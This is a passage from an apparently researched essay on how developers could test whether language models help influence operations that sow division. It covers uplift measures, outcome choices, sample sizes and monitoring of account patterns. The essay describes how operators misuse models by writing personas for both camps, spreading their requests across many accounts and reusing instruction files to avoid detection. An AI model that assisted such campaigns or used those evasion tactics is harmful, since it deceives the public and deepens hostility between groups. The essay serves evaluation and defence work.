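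That distinction matters because more manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. Othering was correlated with more belief change, and appeals to fear and guilt with less, though the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies only partly address the manipulation of groups and don't cover using a model to write content for influence campaigns.

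#### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, defines this risk as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers.

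Division fits that definition fairly well. An operator who poses as cyclists to convince drivers that all cyclists despise them is distorting beliefs through deception. But the definition doesn't mention hostility between groups, and a developer could probably satisfy the Code by measuring only conversion.

The Code's standards for testing may matter more than its definition. The Code requires evaluations to be valid outside the laboratory, and testers to try as hard to make a model behave dangerously as the people likely to misuse it would. This seems to imply that a developer who considers two-sided operations a realistic threat should test for them, although the Code doesn't say so.

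#### Tests of whether a model will help

Anthropic runs simulated conversations that follow the tactics an influence operator might use, step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94% of the time. These scores measure the model's conduct, so they reflect division only if the simulated operator asks for something recognisably divisive.

Before launching Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign on their own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes the Mythos Preview test, which used a simulated social media platform with moderation and opposition to the campaign. Anthropic tested a version of the model with less training to refuse, because it wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. One scenario was voter suppression, which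 can succeed without making anybody more hostile. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on autonomous influence operations and on a new set of conversations about election integrity. Its safety report on Mythos 5.1 again covers autonomous operations.

Other researchers test only whether a model will try to influence someone. The Attempt to Persuade Eval scores attempts at persuasion, including on harmful topics. Akbulut and colleagues describe a similar test, PersuSafety, which checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks. Researchers could easily add to such tests a request to make one party's voters despise the other's. The result would show whether the model would write such material, but not whether the material worked.

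### Deciding what to compare

To measure division, a developer first has to decide who the imagined operator is and how much money they have. A troll farm with eighty staff on its American desk probably already employs people who know both camps. A small advertising agency may not, so a model that can write like a member of either camp would help the agency more.

The best reason to expect more two-sided operations, as argued earlier, is that models supply knowledge of a second camp. That argument suggests a test in which two teams have the same budget but only one has the model, and each team prepares personas for one camp and then for a second. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team without the model needs 100 hours for the first camp and 90 for the second, while the team with the model needs 40 and 10. The model has cut the work by 60% for the first camp and 89% for the second,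 so it makes two-sided operations in particular more attractive. If the team with the model had needed 36 hours for the second camp, the saving would be 60% for both, and the model would only reduce the work of operations in general.

Anthropic assesses uplift, the extra capability that AI gives an actor, by speed, scale and depth. It applies these measures to cyber attacks, but they also suit influence operations. In a two-sided operation, speed could be the time between a news event and the first believable comments from both sets of personas. Scale could be the number of personas one employee can run without mixing them up. Depth could be how long real members of each camp accept a persona as one of their own.

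Depth is the hardest to measure because it needs the right judges. Olejnik used a language model to rate personas, a method that may reward stereotypes. A better test would show gun owners a mix of real posts by gun owners and invented ones, ask which were real, and then do the same with supporters of gun control. All three measures describe what the operator gains, so a developer would still need a separate measure of what happens to readers.

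#### The comparison without the model

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a baseline without generative AI. Both comparisons are sensible for measuring what AI has contributed overall, but they overstate what a single new model adds, because an operator without access to that model can already use an open-weight one.

Running both comparisons would be better. Comparing against a team with no AI would show how much the technology has changed the problem, which matters most to governments. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the more important comparison is against a team using the best open-weight model, because it would show what the release would change. Google DeepMind already considers what other public models can do when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

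The posts also need a baseline. Operators can repost real people's insults for free, so an evaluation should compare machine-written insults with real ones rather than with no post at all.

#### Audience and unit

The participants have to include both camps, and researchers have to record each person's camp before the test starts. Researchers also have to match the audience to the tactic. A persona posing as a cyclist should be tested on drivers if it insults drivers, and on cyclists if it tries to stir up cyclists. Averaging the results from the two audiences could hide a strong effect on one of them.

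Results from one country may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with Britain and the United States. A test of division between American parties would therefore be weak evidence about religious division in Malaysia, where at least one operator has used Claude.

Single messages are the easiest to test, but harmless chatter like the Internet Research Agency's would score zero. Researchers could detect any trust that such chatter builds only by showing people one account's posts over days or weeks. A test of a whole campaign would also show each camp what the personas on the other side were posting. This is the most realistic option, but it also needs the most people, for the reasons below.

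### Choosing an outcome

Five outcomes are reasonable candidates, and each would catch something different.

| Outcome | What researchers would ask | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other side | A rating from 0 to 100 | Dislike | People may be rating politicians rather than neighbours |
| Perceived polarization | A guess at the other side's views, checked against its real answers | Damage from fake, obnoxious opponents | A wrong guess need not come with dislike |
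| Spread of opinion | Positions on an issue, with each person's camp known | Camps moving apart | Misses hostility between people who don't change their positions |
| Trust in elections | Whether officials counted the votes fairly | Attacks on shared beliefs | Both camps can lose trust together |
| Willingness to cooperate | A choice to share money or work with the other side | Practical consequences | A small choice in an experiment may not predict a large one outside it |

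Warmth toward the other side is a better main measure of division than the usual thermometer gap, because the gap also grows when people become fonder of their own party, even if their feelings toward the other side don't change.

Perceived polarization may be easier to change than affective polarization. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the effect on the perceived gap between the parties was nearly twice as large. If answers to both questions vary equally from person to person, a test of perceptions would need only about 30% as many participants. Testing perceptions also has an ethical advantage, because there is a correct answer and researchers can tell participants at the end what the other side really thinks.

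Spread of opinion is worth measuring only if researchers know which camp each person belongs to. In the earlier example, where two camps were pushed from 40 and 60 to 38 and 62, researchers would need about 390 people per group to detect the change by tracking the camps separately, and about 560 by comparing total variance.

Tomz and Weeks found that telling people about foreign interference can greatly change their trust in elections. Researchers would have to report trust separately for each camp, because a loss of trust that both camps share doesn't necessarily divide them.

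A drop in people's willingness to cooperate is closest to what a rival would gain from division. Akbulut and colleagues let participants in the policy study give up some of a $3 bonus for a cause, and researchers could similarly ask people to share a bonus with a supporter of the other party. They should also ask what participants expect the other person to do, because cooperation in the stag hunt collapses when the hunters lose confidence in each other, even if neither dislikes the other. A feeling thermometer would not detect that loss of confidence.

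Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance. If they test five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the model affects none of them, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. They can correct for this by testing each outcome at 1%, but they would then need about 50% more people.

### How many people a test needs

The standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

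n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their ratings and d is the smallest difference the test should detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

With a standard deviation of 25 degrees on the feeling thermometer, detecting a difference of 2 degrees takes about 2,450 people per group. Detecting 1 degree takes about 9,800, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. Researchers need far fewer people if they also ask for a rating before the test and adjust for it. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the ratings before and after.

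| Difference to detect | People per group | People per group with an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 390 | 140 |
| 2 degrees | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 degree | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 degrees | 39,200 | 14,100 |

Piccardi and colleagues found changes of 2 to 2.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer after altering people's feeds for a week. The 3,749 Americans in Google DeepMind's studies were split across three subjects and three conditions, about 420 per group. If the researchers had added a thermometer question at the end of the policy study, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 5 degrees or more between two of those groups.

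The bottom row matters most for a misuse evaluation, because uplift is the difference between two effects. Suppose genuine hostile posts lower warmth by 2 degrees and machine-written ones lower it by 2.5. Researchers can show that either kind is harmful by comparing it with no hostile posts. But to show that the model made the posts more harmful, they have to detect the half-degree difference between the two kinds, which takes 39,200 people per group, or 14,100 if each person also gave an earlier rating.

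Testing a whole campaign requires more participants. If people talk to each other in small forums, members of the same forum will tend to give similar ratings, so each additional person provides less information. With forums of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' ratings, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large. To detect a change of 2 degrees, researchers would need about 3,560 people per condition, in 356 forums.

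A developer that releases several models a year can't run a large human trial for each one. It would make more sense to run a trial occasionally, to find out how much a given dose of hostile posts affects division. For each new model, the developer would measure only how many convincing personas a small team can run, for how many camps and at what cost. This proposal is an inference from the sample sizes and the cost estimates. It would fail if a new model wrote posts much more divisive than those in the last trial, so the developer would need to repeat the trial when the writing changed noticeably.

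### When every request looks harmless

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are particularly hard to apply to operations that argue both sides of an issue. Requests for a short, angry post against gun control and for one in favour are both legitimate, because people use such posts to practise for a debate, teach a class, write a novel or take part in politics. The harm comes from one person publishing both under invented names, which cannot be seen in either request.

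Developers also have good reasons to want a model that writes equally well for both sides. In one of its safety reports, Anthropic covers political even-handedness, election integrity and malicious influence campaigns in separate sections. Tests of even-handedness typically give a model the same task from opposing political positions, such as writing essays for and against a policy, and compare the quality of the answers and the number of refusals. A model does well if it helps both sides equally.

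An operator who runs personas on both sides of a dispute also wants an even-handed model. A biased model would write convincing personas for one camp and weak ones for the other, so a high score for even-handedness partly measures how useful the model would be for this kind of misuse. Making models biased would be a bad solution, since it would hurt millions of honest users and operators could still use a second model for the other side. Refusing all partisan writing would be fair to both sides but would block a lot of ordinary political speech.

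A developer should look for two-sided operations in the pattern of requests across an account. The French agency LKM had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite slants, in a fixed format and under invented bylines. Thousands of these articles together didn't look like ordinary editing, though any one of them might have.

Even at the account level, false alarms would be common because operators are rare. Suppose a million accounts ask for political writing and 100 of them belong to two-sided operators. A detector that catches 90% of the operators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 90 operators and about 1,000 innocent accounts. About one flagged account in twelve would belong to an operator. That may be accurate enough to choose accounts for a human to review, but not to ban them automatically.

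Operators can also spread their requests across accounts. The person behind the fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League rotated through 29 Claude accounts, according to Anthropic. An operator writing for both camps could use a separate account for each, and neither account would look two-sided. But operators often leave other links between their requests. Anthropic found some who reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

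Developers could test their monitoring with simulated accounts. Some would imitate influence operators and others would imitate debate coaches, novelists or pollsters, with all of them making similar individual requests. Developers would measure the share of operators caught and the share of honest users wrongly flagged, with separate results for operators who used one account and those who used several. This too is an inference from the published cases, not an established method. Its main advantage is that developers can run it without making anyone hostile.

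### Objections to testing for division

Bail and colleagues' ethical objection applies mainly to trials on people, since testing for 2-degree effects would mean trying to make about 2,450 people like their neighbours less. Party loyalty is often a deeply held personal belief, and King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the subject is such a belief.

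Using invented material and debriefing participants can reduce the harm. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their studies, then explained the deception in a video and made participants pass a quiz on it. Researchers could similarly invent two rival groups, although people who have just learned of a group are unlikely to hate its opponents the way some partisans do.

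Researchers could also build on Piccardi and colleagues' method by recruiting consenting people who already see hostile posts and replacing some of those posts with machine-written ones. The amount of hostility in their feeds would stay about the same, and researchers could still compare the two kinds of post. They would have to stop the trial if the machine-written posts were clearly worse, and check afterwards that people's ratings had recovered.

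Another fair objection is that the effects are too small to matter. A change of 2 degrees that fades within a week is far from a catastrophe by OpenAI's definition. But a small average can hide a large effect on a few people, and the effects of repeated exposure might add up. Whether they do is unknown, and a one-week trial is too short to find out. A long trial with fewer people might be more useful to a developer than a short, very large one.

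The strongest objection is that distribution limits these operations more than content does. Participants in a trial are guaranteed to see the posts, while most real operations reach hardly anyone. If a model makes posts twice as divisive but the operator still has only 400 followers, little changes. Developers could respond by reporting the effect on each reader separately from how many readers an operator could expect to reach on a given budget. Anthropic's simulated platform at least includes obstacles to spreading content, but records of real operations are better evidence of reach than simulated readers are.

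Because of similar doubts, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before it. This is largely right for models that people can use only through the developer's own service, because the developer can see real operators' requests. As two-sided operations show, the pattern in those requests can be more informative than any single answer.

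Testing can partly make up for the limits of monitoring. Anthropic says it cannot follow an operation once the content goes live, so it relies on platforms and outside researchers to learn what happened next. A developer also needs some idea of what to look for, and simulated operations could provide examples before real ones appear.

The argument for monitoring largely fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't see the requests users make and can't withdraw the model after discovering a problem. Any test of how much the model would help a two-sided operator has to happen before release, because the developer can do very little about the result afterwards.
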